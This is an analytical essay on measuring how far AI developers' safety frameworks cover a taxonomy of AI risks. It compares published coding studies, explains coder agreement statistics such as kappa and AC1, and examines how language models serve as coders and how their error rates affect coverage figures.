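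A framework can also keep a subject but change the wording of its commitment. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to testing its safeguards with external red teams. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind first said that it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), and later that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI's scores fell in both cases, though a yes-or-no grid could easily have recorded no change.

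Analysts can reasonably avoid penalizing such language too heavily. Nobody knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a developer that commits too early may have to either keep a useless measure or break its commitment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that outside auditors can hold a company to account even without a firm public commitment.

The best solution is to record whether each component is firm or discretionary, and to calculate depth both with and without the discretionary components. A risk with a firm threshold, a firm evaluation and a discretionary safeguard then has a depth of 100% with the safeguard and 67% without it. Readers can use the lower figure to see what a company has promised and the higher one to see what it has thought about.

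### Requests and demands in OpenAI's framework

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on the force of the framework's wording. The paper uses affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible, easy or difficult for particular people. For example, a low wall allows people to sit on it, and a locked door keeps out anyone without a key. The theory began in psychology and is often used by designers, and researchers have started to apply it to policies.

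In the version that Coggins and colleagues chose, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest terms because people can't work around them, while "allow" is neutral. The analysis also considers who is acting and under what conditions. The researchers applied the terms to three decision-makers in OpenAI's April 2025 framework: the company's leadership (the chief executive or a person he designates), an internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

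They also matched the framework to the Repository's 24 subdomains, which makes their study a coverage analysis as well. Their codes were:

| Code | Subdomains | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | 0 | 0% |
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | 13% |
| Requests some research | 3 | 13% |
| Allows evaluation | 18 | 75% |

Hardly any framework would forbid a company to test for something, so saying that a framework "allows" testing for a risk means little more than that it does not mention it. Coverage is therefore 13% if only evaluation counts and 25% if research counts too.

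Two of the six filled cells are debatable. Coggins and colleagues count governance failure as partly evaluated because OpenAI tests whether AI could improve itself faster than the company's oversight can keep up. This seems a loose match, since the Repository's entry is mainly about regulation and oversight in general. They count competitive dynamics as a research subject because of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must, among other conditions, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. But as Coggins and colleagues point out, the clause makes OpenAI more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities. It seems odd to count a clause that accommodates competitive pressure as coverage of that risk. Without these two cells, the figures fall to 8% and 17%.

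The study's main conclusion is that the framework guarantees no safety practice. The evidence includes a sentence that lets OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints. The leadership can also reject the group's recommendations, and the board has oversight but no duty to step in. Counting thresholds and safeguards would not reveal this problem, because a single sentence about who decides can make every safeguard in the document discretionary.

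Some of the codes go further than the text supports. Coggins and colleagues say that OpenAI's framework "encourages" the company to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities, because the company removed the "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI said it removed them because they had played no part in its operations. "Allows" would fit better, since a framework without requirements below "High" permits such deployments but doesn't promote them.

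The definition also partly explains the absence of demands. The researchers argue, among other things, that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every published framework, so by this standard none could demand anything, and the code couldn't distinguish a strict framework from a loose one. The law has also changed since they wrote. Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A repeat of the analysis would be better if it coded the strength of the wording and the means of enforcement separately.

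Coggins and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They studied one framework and three decision-makers, and did not systematically examine how the document interacts with regulation.

The two studies differ most sharply on the board's Safety and Security Committee. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight, based on passages saying that the committee can review decisions and that the board may reverse them. Coggins and colleagues coded the same passages as requests. They doubted that the oversight was robust, partly because, they said, the chief executive helped lead the committee. Their source for this is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which can't show who sat on it in September 2025. If he had left by then, that objection would fail, but the passages would still say only that the board "may" reverse a decision.

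## Agreement between coders

Stelling and colleagues judged the oversight of OpenAI's board far more favourably than Coggins and colleagues did, but the two teams used different codebooks. Coders who share a codebook also disagree about some cells, and the more often they do, the less precise the coverage figure is. To find out how often, an analyst has a second person code the grid without seeing the first person's codes and then compares the two sets. Several statistics can be used for this comparison, and they can give values as far apart as 0.28 and 0.88 for the same codes.

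### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cells to which both coders give the same code. With a yes-or-no code, each cell belongs to one of four groups: both coders mark it covered (*a* cells), only the first does (*b*), only the second does (*c*) or neither does (*d*). Raw agreement is then

$$p_o = \frac{a + d}{a + b + c + d}$$

Some of this agreement would occur even if the coders guessed. *Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa*, a text on medical measurement, describes a panel that reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. But two reviewers who each picked 80% of the operations at random and called them appropriate would agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

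Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, proposed kappa to correct for this. If the first coder marks a share $p_1$ of the cells as covered and the second a share $p_2$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad\text{where}\qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

The term $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the coders' agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It suits two coders and codes with no natural order.

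### Three grids with 90% agreement

Suppose two coders each code 10 frameworks on the Repository's 24 subdomains, which makes 240 cells, and they disagree on 24 cells. Raw agreement is 90% in all three grids below.

| | Even split | Even split, sparse grid | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coders: covered | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| Only the first coder | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Only the second coder | 12 | 12 | 0 |
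| Neither | 180 | 210 | 180 |
| First coder's coverage figure | 20% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Second coder's coverage figure | 20% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 86% | 68% |
| **Kappa** | **0.69** | **0.28** | **0.69** |
| AC1 (explained below) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

In the first grid, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. In the sparse grid, the coders leave so many cells empty that two people guessing at the same rate would agree on 86% of all cells. The coders achieve only 4 of the 14 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) describes values above 0.6 as high agreement, so the first grid would qualify and the second would fall far short, even though the coders disagree on 24 cells in each.

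*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) treats this as one of kappa's two paradoxes. It is often called the prevalence problem because it depends on how common each code is. Coverage grids are especially prone to it. Google DeepMind's framework fills about 4 of the 24 cells and Meta's only one or two, so a strict coding of narrow frameworks could easily produce a grid as sparse as the second one.

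The low kappa at least partly reflects real disagreement, so the common practice of dismissing it as an artefact and quoting the 90% agreement instead goes too far. In the sparse grid, at least one coder marked 30 of the 240 cells as covered, and the two agreed on only 6 of those. A third coder who marked every cell as not covered, without opening any of the documents, would have a kappa of zero but would still agree with the first coder on 222 cells, or 92.5%, which is more than the second coder did after reading them.

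The low value is also imprecise. The formula from Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* gives a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.80 for the first grid and about 0.07 to 0.49 for the sparse one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats cells as independent, while one ambiguous passage can cause disagreements in several cells of the same framework.

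### What AC1 changes

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed an alternative called AC1 that is more stable when one code dominates. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two codes, with π as the average of the two coders' coverage figures,

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1 - \pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1 - \pi)}$$

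AC1 is based on the idea that coders guess only on cells they find hard, and that few cells are hard when nearly all of them get the same code. Chance agreement is therefore 32% in the first grid and 14% in the sparse one, compared with 68% and 86% under kappa. So as the grid empties, AC1 rises slightly and kappa falls sharply.

Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is the better choice for unordered codes such as "covered" and "not covered". There is a reason for caution with a coverage grid, because AC1 is higher for the first coder and the coder who reads nothing (0.92) than for the two coders who did the work. An analyst with a sparse grid can reasonably publish AC1 beside kappa, but not in place of it. It is better still to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these statistics, along with the share of marked cells that both coders marked (60% in the first grid and 20%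 in the sparse one).

### When all the disagreements go one way

In the third grid, the first coder marks all 24 disputed cells as covered and the second marks none of them, so the first reports 25% coverage and the second 15%. Raw agreement is still 90% and AC1 is unchanged, but kappa rises slightly, from 0.688 to 0.692. This is Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox, that kappa can be higher when the coders' totals differ than when they match.

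None of the three statistics shows that one coder is far more generous than the other. All 24 disagreements go the same way, which would happen about once in 8 million grids if each were equally likely to go either way, so the coders must be applying different rules. Perhaps one accepts a bare mention and the other requires a threshold. This is easier to fix than scattered disagreement, since one added line in the codebook may settle most of the cells. The analyst can detect the pattern by comparing the coders' totals.

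### Ordered codes and more than two coders

Unweighted kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. This is a poor fit for SaferAI's seven-step scale, where the difference between 10% and 25% is minor but a difference between 0% and 90% suggests that one coder overlooked relevant text. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that counts larger disagreements more heavily.

Suppose two coders sort 100 cells into "none", "partial" and "full", and each uses the three codes 65, 23 and 12 times. If they disagree on 14 cells, kappa is 0.73 whichever codes they confuse. If a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one, weighted kappa is 0.79 when all 14 disagreements are one step apart and 0.58 when all 14 are between "none" and "full".

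The analyst also has to justify the choice of weights. On SaferAI's scale, moving from 0% to 10% and moving from 50% to 75% are both one step, but the second is worth two and a half times as many points. If the scores go into an average, weights based on points fit better than weights based on steps.

Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of coders, with ordered or unordered codes, and when some coders have skipped cells. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the coders' codes were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha still has the prevalence problem. It is 0.69 in the first grid and 0.28 in the sparse one, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

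### Four ways to organise the coding

In independent double coding, two people code every cell separately and then discuss their differences. This takes twice as much work as single coding, but it is the simplest procedure that yields an agreement statistic for the whole grid. The analyst has to save the original codes, because the discussion is meant to resolve differences and so brings agreement close to 100%.

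Stelling and colleagues used consensus review. One researcher first scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. Reviewers can catch a missed passage or a score inconsistent with a similar company's. But they start from someone else's score, and people tend to leave a score unchanged if it is defensible. Kappa also can't be calculated, because no two researchers scored the same items independently.

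Governance was the only group of criteria with a different initial scorer, which makes comparisons between groups less secure than comparisons between companies. A slightly generous scorer is generous to all 12 companies, so their order on those criteria stays mostly the same. Governance also had by far the highest peer ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, which is plausible, but a more lenient scorer would produce the same pattern.

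Using a single coder who publishes reasons takes even less work. The codes may be consistent, but nobody can tell which reflect the document and which reflect the coder's habits.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a grid much like a coverage grid in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. It pairs 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and records whether the insurer, in its public materials, claims to cover the threat, excludes it, leaves the matter unclear ("silent") or takes no position. Three people coded each of the 1,430 cells independently, then discussed their disagreements. Cells that remained contested got the more conservative code. The paper reports its agreement statistics in supplementary material, separately from its headline percentages.

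### How a tie-break moves the total

A conservative tie-break, which counts every disputed cell as not covered, biases the coverage figure downward. In the first grid, both coders report 20% coverage, but this rule gives a published figure of 15%. Counting every disputed cell as covered gives 25%. In the sparse grid, the same two rules give 2.5% and 12.5%, a fivefold difference.

For two coders and a yes-or-no code, the size of the shift depends only on raw agreement:

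$$\text{average of the two coders} - \text{conservative figure} = \frac{1 - p_o}{2}$$

At 90% raw agreement, the conservative rule lowers coverage scores by 5 percentage points. Raw agreement is useful for calculating this loss, despite its other faults. Vaguely worded frameworks lose more than clear ones because coders disagree most about vague passages.

With three coders, a rule that requires unanimity misses more covered cells than one that requires a majority. If each coder independently recognises a covered cell 90% of the time, the unanimity rule counts it as covered only 73% of the time, while the majority rule does so 97% of the time. Discussion before the tie-break, as in the insurance study, should reduce the number of missed cells.

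With more than two codes, it can be unclear even whether a rule for contested cells raises or lowers a percentage. Leung and colleagues coded 243 cells as claimed cover, which is 17.0% of the grid but 52.7% of the 461 cells with any position. Their rule downgrades a contested claim of cover to "silent", which lowers both percentages. But it can also downgrade a contested exclusion to "no position", which removes the cell from the 461 and raises the second percentage. If the rule removed 25 exclusions, restoring them would lower the 52.7% to exactly 50%, and claimed cover would no longer have a majority.

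A conservative rule for resolving ties should work against the analyst's own argument. An analyst who wants to show that frameworks have gaps should resolve ties as covered, because resolving them as not covered would help create the gaps.

### Agreement in a real study

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) follows that principle. Perez, a law professor, wanted to know how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models from different companies independently coded 1,400 reported incidents. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm. After Perez resolved their disagreements, 1,213 incidents remained. The models also coded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. The chance figures below are derived from the other two columns.

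| Decision | Raw agreement | Chance agreement (approximate) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 83% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 63% | 0.46 |
| Was a stop feasible? | 60% | 41% | 0.32 |

The first two decisions have almost the same kappa despite an 11-point difference in raw agreement. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when most incidents belong to one category, as they do here, and recommends reading it alongside the raw rate. This argument is fair for the first two decisions but much weaker for the third, where raw agreement is only 60%.

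Most of the disagreement in the third row was over whether a stop was "available but not used" or "possible but absent" when an operator could have switched off its system but had no legal duty to do so. The coders split on this in 273 of the 972 incidents where nothing stopped the system. Coders who measure coverage have a similar problem distinguishing a discretionary safeguard from no safeguard.

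Perez tested the codebook in three pilots and added a rule wherever the coders disagreed. Kappa for the stop mechanism rose from 0.23 to 0.56 and then to 0.77 in the last pilot, which used new incidents, but fell to 0.46 on the full set. A different mix of incidents may explain part of the drop, but reporting only the final pilot would have made agreement look much higher. Agreement statistics should be calculated from the cells behind the published figure.

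Perez argues that harmful systems are seldom stopped, so the tie-break works against that claim by counting a system as stopped wherever coders still disagree. Under this rule, nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and resolving the disputed cases the other way raises the figure to about 86%. Readers learn more about the headline result from seeing both figures than from kappa.

### Agreeing on the wrong code

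Coding is reliable if coders applying the same rules assign the same codes, and valid if those codes measure what the analyst claims to measure. A codebook that counts any mention of a risk as coverage could be almost perfectly reliable without being valid. For example, every coder would record that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covers persuasion, even though the policy mentions persuasion only to exclude it.

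Disagreements between two coders put a lower limit on their average error rate. If each cell has a right answer, one coder must be wrong whenever the two give different yes-or-no codes. With 24 disagreements in 240 cells, at least 24 of the 480 codes are wrong, which is an error rate of 5%. The actual rate could be much higher, because both coders may be wrong about any of the other 216 cells.

Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the two models had agreed and changed the code in 5 (21%). Perez deliberately chose harder and higher-stakes cases, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole set, but few studies re-examine codes on which the coders agreed.

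Coding rules that raise agreement can also determine the finding. Perez reports that the missing element was legal rather than technical in 506 of the 632 incidents (80%) where a stop was possible but absent. Under the codebook, coders had to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, and this rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506. If all 249 were classed as technical instead, the legal share would fall to 41% and the conclusion would reverse. That is an extreme reading, but Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on how these harms are classified. The legal share is 83% among incidents where both coders agreed on feasibility, but this is weak support because both had been instructed to class these harms as legal.

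The insurance study has a similar rule. If an insurer names a threat on its product page, the coders record a claim of cover, regardless of the contract's terms. Leung and colleagues chose the rule because others can replicate it, and they say that it measures public claims and gives an upper bound on cover. The codebook is therefore generous, and the conservative tie-break doesn't cancel that out.

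Coders on one team may also share a point of view. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third of the 12 frameworks in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and nothing suggests that it affected the score. But agreement among SaferAI's own reviewers couldn't show whether it did, and an outside coder's scores would be better evidence.

### Can published reasons replace a statistic?

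Stelling and colleagues accept that scoring involves judgement and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. Their main safeguard is to publish their reasoning so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

Publishing the coders' reasons shows which cells are doubtful and why. No agreement statistic can do this; kappa, for example, gives only the overall level of agreement. Google DeepMind's puzzling score of 10% for justifying exclusions was noticed because the rule and the reasoning are both public. In Perez's study, the coders' written reasons showed how much the deepfake rule affected the results. Such reasons are more useful than a kappa of 0.7 to a developer that wants to contest a score or a regulator interested in one risk.

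Quotations provide weaker support for totals and rankings. SaferAI's rationale runs to more than 100,000 words, or nearly seven hours of reading, not counting the frameworks themselves, so few people will check enough of it to estimate an error rate. A reader who sees a score next to a well-chosen quotation is also likely to find it reasonable, and might have found a different score just as reasonable. Quotations help least with empty cells, where the most likely mistake is that the coder overlooked a passage.

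Anthropic and OpenAI are one percentage point apart at the top of SaferAI's ranking, as are Meta and Google DeepMind further down. Readers can't tell from the reasons given for the scores whether a second team would have put either pair in the same order. To judge that, they need to know how much scores vary between coders.

With little work, a second researcher could get a rough but useful estimate of agreement by scoring a random tenth of SaferAI's 780 pairs without seeing the original scores. If the two agreed on 80% of those 78 pairs, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. In a sparse coverage grid, a random tenth would contain hardly any covered cells, so the second coder should recode every cell that the first marked as covered, mixed in with a random selection of the empty ones. The analyst can then report separately how often the second coder confirmed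 a covered cell and how often they found coverage in one marked empty.

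## Language models as coders

Analysts increasingly use language models as coders, as Perez did for AI incidents, because a person can recode a tenth of a grid in a few days but can't recode a thousand documents every time the reference list changes. The MIT group behind the Repository has run two large projects this way. People made the final decision on every cell in one project, while the other relies largely on the model's codes, with spot-checks.

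### From 200 companies to 4,800 cells

For the first project, Saeri and colleagues took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. With a row for each company and a column for each of the Repository's 24 risks, the grid has 4,800 cells. The team filled it in five steps:

1. They searched company websites, retrieved annual reports by hand and had AI agents look for documents the searches had missed. Later they asked companies to correct the record, and 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.
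2. A language model screened 13,999 search results and recommended which to keep. It agreed with 80% of a sample of 86 human decisions, and a person made the final choice. This left 539 documents.
3. A program searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "machine learning", "deepfake" and "red teaming". It cut out up to 2,000 characters around each match and merged matches that lay close together, which produced 7,085 passages.
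4. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, judged whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, which of the 24. It had to supply a quotation for each risk and rate its own confidence.
5. For each company and risk, a human reviewer went through the model's classifications, with the passages and original documents to hand, and decided whether the company acknowledged the risk.

The program handled only English, so someone fluent in Chinese searched seven Chinese documents by hand. The paper mentions 541 English-language documents, which can't be right because the whole set has only 539, but the difference is too small to affect the results.

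A risk that a company mentions only once can be missed at any step. If the search, the keywords, the model and the reviewer each catch 95% of such mentions, only 81% reach the final grid. The reviewer is better at removing wrong codes than at restoring missing ones, because the review starts from what the model has flagged.

The 100 largest companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 of the 24 risks (12%), and 32 companies acknowledged none. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. These figures show whether companies acknowledged a risk, not how deeply they addressed it. The team also tried to record companies' responses, and found that 71 of the 100 largest reported some measure against AI risks. But the companies rarely gave enough detail to link a measure to a particular risk, so the study can't show which risks have safeguards.

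The sample also leaves out privately held developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and the team excluded model cards. The 12% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much safety frameworks cover, but analysts can use the same procedure to study frameworks.

### Agreement between the model and people

To test the model, human coders independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. Saeri and colleagues then compared the model with the people, and the people with each other:

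| Decision | Measure | Between two people | Between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any risk? | Kappa | 0.43–0.72 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Which risks? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.48–0.64 | 0.51–0.76 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. It suits the second decision because a passage can have several labels. In one of the study's example passages, the chip maker Intel warns that models may amplify society's biases and that people can manipulate models into producing "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". The published coding has two labels, discrimination and fraud. A coder who added AI security vulnerabilities, because of the word "manipulated", would share two labels out of three with the published coding, a similarity of 0.67. A coder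 who chose disinformation instead of fraud would share one out of three, or 0.33. Both alternatives are defensible, so a mean around 0.6 doesn't necessarily indicate careless coding.

The model generally agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, although the ranges overlap. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of software engineering research, found much the same with a list of similar length. Two people sorted 88 papers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.62, and the model's kappa with each of them was between 0.64 and 0.80. On a simpler code with three options, the model agreed with the people no better than they agreed with each other. Its kappas with them were 0.59 to 0.68, and their kappa with each other was 0.68.

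The model may get good results because it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose two people each judge 85% of passages correctly, a model judges 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. The people then agree with each other on 74.5% of passages, and the model agrees with each of them on 81.5%. But a model that misreads passages the same way people do would also agree with them often, and the agreement statistics don't show which explanation is right. Saeri and colleagues use the comparison to argue that the model is no worse than a human coder. That claim is reasonable, but matching a human coder is a low standard when two people reach a kappa of only 0.43.

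The sample has two other limits. Saeri and colleagues stratified it by whether a passage acknowledged a risk, which probably made acknowledgements more common in the sample than in the full set. Kappa tends to fall as one code becomes rarer, so it could be lower across all 7,085 passages. The coders also saw only passages that the keyword search had found, so the test can't detect a risk that a company described without using any of the 165 terms.

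### The map of a thousand governance documents

The second project codes the laws, standards and other documents in AGORA, CSET's archive. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues) presented a pilot in October 2025. According to CSET's notice of the same title, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to code more than 950 documents. Testing 24 risks on six documents gives 144 document-risk pairs, which may be enough to choose a model. But each risk was tested on only six documents, so a model could misread a whole category without the test showing it clearly.

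The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes the current version, which covers more than 1,000 documents, most of them American, from a copy of the archive made on 23 March 2026. The project has evaluated the method's reliability, but a systematic validation study is still under way.

According to learnbydoingwithsteven, a newsletter that summarised the April 2026 update, the team has replaced a five-point scale with three codes since the pilot: no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage. The team also changed the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

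Independent evidence indicates that language models are poor at assigning fine-grained scores. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), models and people scored how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched on each category of a taxonomy. The people largely agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points on a five-point scale. A two-point error can turn a middle score into the highest or lowest. The paper recommends using its system to draft summaries and flag possible differences for human review, not to evaluate documents on its own.

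Using fewer codes should therefore improve agreement between coders, though part of the improvement is automatic because they have fewer ways to disagree. The boundary between "minimal" and "good" coverage also becomes more important. The map's ready-made charts count only documents with good coverage, so a document just below that boundary looks the same as one that never mentions the risk. Differences between the pilot and the update are not reliable evidence of a trend in policy, because the scale, the prompts and the set of documents all changed.

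The "governance failure" category, the Repository's entry for weak regulation and oversight, causes the most trouble. It came first in CSET's list of the most covered risks in the pilot and is still among the top five. An older version of the project's results page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model handled the category too poorly for anyone to use that finding. The current page warns more broadly that the model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a document contains governance language. The newsletter gives "risk management" as an example of a phrase that triggers this error.

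This mistake is understandable because a law that creates an oversight body is a response to weak oversight. But if such a law counts as covering governance failure, so does almost every governance document, and the column no longer distinguishes between them. Safety frameworks are especially vulnerable to this error because all 12 in METR's table contain provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. A model with this bias could mark every one of them as covering governance failure. Each framework would gain 4 percentage points of coverage, and the whole industry would appear to address a risk that few of the frameworks discuss.

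In the study of 200 companies, only 7% of the 100 largest acknowledged governance failure. Annual reports differ from laws, so the two projects' figures should differ too. Saeri and colleagues also used a narrower rule, which required a passage to recognise the risk itself and did not count general statements about good governance.

### Whole documents or passages

An analyst can give the model a whole document or only the passages found by a search. Saeri and colleagues used passages. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) used the full text of 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states to study what the documents allow people to do when a government system affects them. The documents ranged from 465 to 61,967 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the longest had roughly 45,000 words. The model had to support each code with a quotation, and people reviewed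 its work.

A language model can miscode a passage if it doesn't see the rest of the document. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but also says that it creates no enforceable right. A model that received only the notification passage could easily code it as a right. Passages from safety frameworks can lose context in the same way.

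Coding whole documents has its own drawbacks. A model may overlook a single sentence in 45,000 words, or code the text by its general tone, which could explain why governance language gets coded as governance failure. A document may also rely on material that the model isn't given. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) scored files of instructions for AI coding tools, some of which did little more than point to another file. These files scored 0 by themselves but between 2.0 and 3.5 once the model could read the other file. A framework that leaves its safeguards to a companion document would lose marks in the same way.

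Passages give the model a smaller task, but they also give it more chances to be wrong. Saeri and colleagues had about 13 passages for each document with a match. Suppose a document counts as covering a risk if the model flags at least one passage, and that the model wrongly flags 2% of passages for that risk. Over 13 passages, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.98^{13} \approx 0.23$$

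The model codes 98% of passages correctly, yet it wrongly codes nearly a quarter of such documents as mentioning a risk. If a risk appears in three passages, the model has a 97% chance of detecting it, even if it recognises only 70% of real mentions. Both calculations assume independent errors. They suggest that coding by passage misses few repeated risks, but that a person needs to check the positive results, as Saeri and colleagues arranged.

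Their extraction rules would suit safety frameworks less well than annual reports. Keywords can find two pages about AI in a bank's 300-page report, but a framework mentions AI on almost every page. Many matches would be close enough to merge, and the resulting passages could be nearly as long as the sections they came from.

For frameworks, it is probably best to give the model the whole document and ask about one risk at a time. With 12 frameworks and 24 risks, that takes 288 prompts. The codebook can include the rule from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which coded a risk only if a specific passage supported it and never inferred one from the industry a law applied to. A simple program can then check that each passage the model quotes occurs in the document, and a person can read it with the surrounding section.

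### Correcting for the coder's errors

An analyst who knows how often a coder makes each kind of mistake can estimate how far the coverage figure is off. Sensitivity is the share of truly covered cells that the coder marks as covered. Specificity is the share of truly uncovered cells that the coder leaves empty. If *p* is the true coverage and *q* the coverage that the coder is expected to report, then

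$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

The first term is the real coverage that the coder finds, and the second is the coverage that the coder reports by mistake.

Suppose a framework covers 5 of 24 risks and the coder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. On average, the coder correctly marks 4.5 of the 5 covered risks and wrongly marks 15% of the other 19, or 2.85. The total is 7.35, so coverage appears to be 31% instead of 21%. Almost two in five of the marked risks are not actually covered, even though both rates are fairly high. False positives have a large effect when a framework covers few risks, because the coder can wrongly mark any of the many uncovered ones.

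Solving the equation for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With *q* at 0.306, the formula gives (0.306 − 0.15) / 0.75, which is the true 21%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires the two rates to add up to more than 1, since a coder whose rates add up to exactly 1 does no better than random guessing.

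In practice the correction is only as good as the two rates. The table shows the corrected count for the same 7.35 observed risks if sensitivity stays at 0.90 but the analyst assumes a different specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected number of risks |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6 |
| 0.85 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 6.2 |
| 0.95 | 7.2 |

To estimate a specificity of about 0.85 to within five percentage points, an analyst needs roughly 200 cells known to be uncovered. People have to identify those cells by hand, and they disagree with one another too. Kappa and Jaccard similarity can't replace this work because they treat neither coder as correct. The best available reference set is probably one that two people have coded separately and then discussed while consulting the documents.

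A model's error rates differ between risks and between kinds of document. Its specificity may be 0.98 for weapons and close to zero for governance failure, so correcting the results for both risks with a single average would give wrong figures for both. Error rates measured on annual reports may not apply to safety frameworks, which use far more of the vocabulary that causes models to make coding errors.

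Even with the right rates, the formula is accurate enough to be useful for averages but not for single frameworks. If errors are independent, the count for the framework above will usually fall between 4 and 11. The correction turns a 4 into 0.5 risks and an 11 into 9.9, though the framework covers five in either case. An observed count of 3 gives a corrected count below zero. For the average of 12 such frameworks, the corrected figure will usually be between 3.7 and 6.3. But the formula can't identify which cells are wrong, so it can't show whether a particular company has overlooked a particular risk.

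Errors distort comparisons between frameworks less. If the model makes errors at these rates for both companies, the expected difference between their frameworks is 0.75 times the true difference, so a lead of four risks would appear as three on average.

Human review can raise specificity well above the model's own. In Saeri and colleagues' final codes, none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the centralisation of power, competitive dynamics, loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common picture of the facts) or AI welfare, which left all 400 cells for these risks empty. If each cell had even a 1% chance of containing a false entry after review, and the errors were independent, all 400 would be empty only about 2% of the time. The empty cells don't help to estimate sensitivity, because missed mentions would also leave cells empty. After such a review, the remaining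 effort should go into searching a random sample of the empty cells.

### Shared errors and changes of model

The clearest benefit of using language models as coders is scale, since no small team could check 1,000 governance documents against 24 risks every few months. Analysts can also rerun a saved prompt when the reference list gains a category, which removes much of the work of rescoring old frameworks. Models avoid the fatigue and growing leniency that can affect human coders partway through scoring, although their answers can vary from one run to the next.

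The same consistency makes a language model's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose 12 frameworks each cover 5 of 24 risks, and the model wrongly fills 15% of the 228 uncovered cells, or about 34. If the errors are scattered at random, each risk's column gains one or two. If they all come from a few misunderstood categories, they could fill nearly three columns for risks that no framework covers. Total coverage is the same either way, but in the second case an analyst would report that the industry deals with three risks it ignores.

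Running the model five times and taking the most common answer removes some random errors, but not a misunderstanding that recurs in every run. It may even create false confidence, because the runs would largely agree with each other. In a check of 200 coded statements reported in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), one person and one AI agent agreed on 95.5% of the stances, with a kappa of 0.93. However, the agent ran on the same language model as the original coding, and the paper warns that agreement "does not exclude shared errors". The human coder still makes the check more convincing than a second run of the model would have been.

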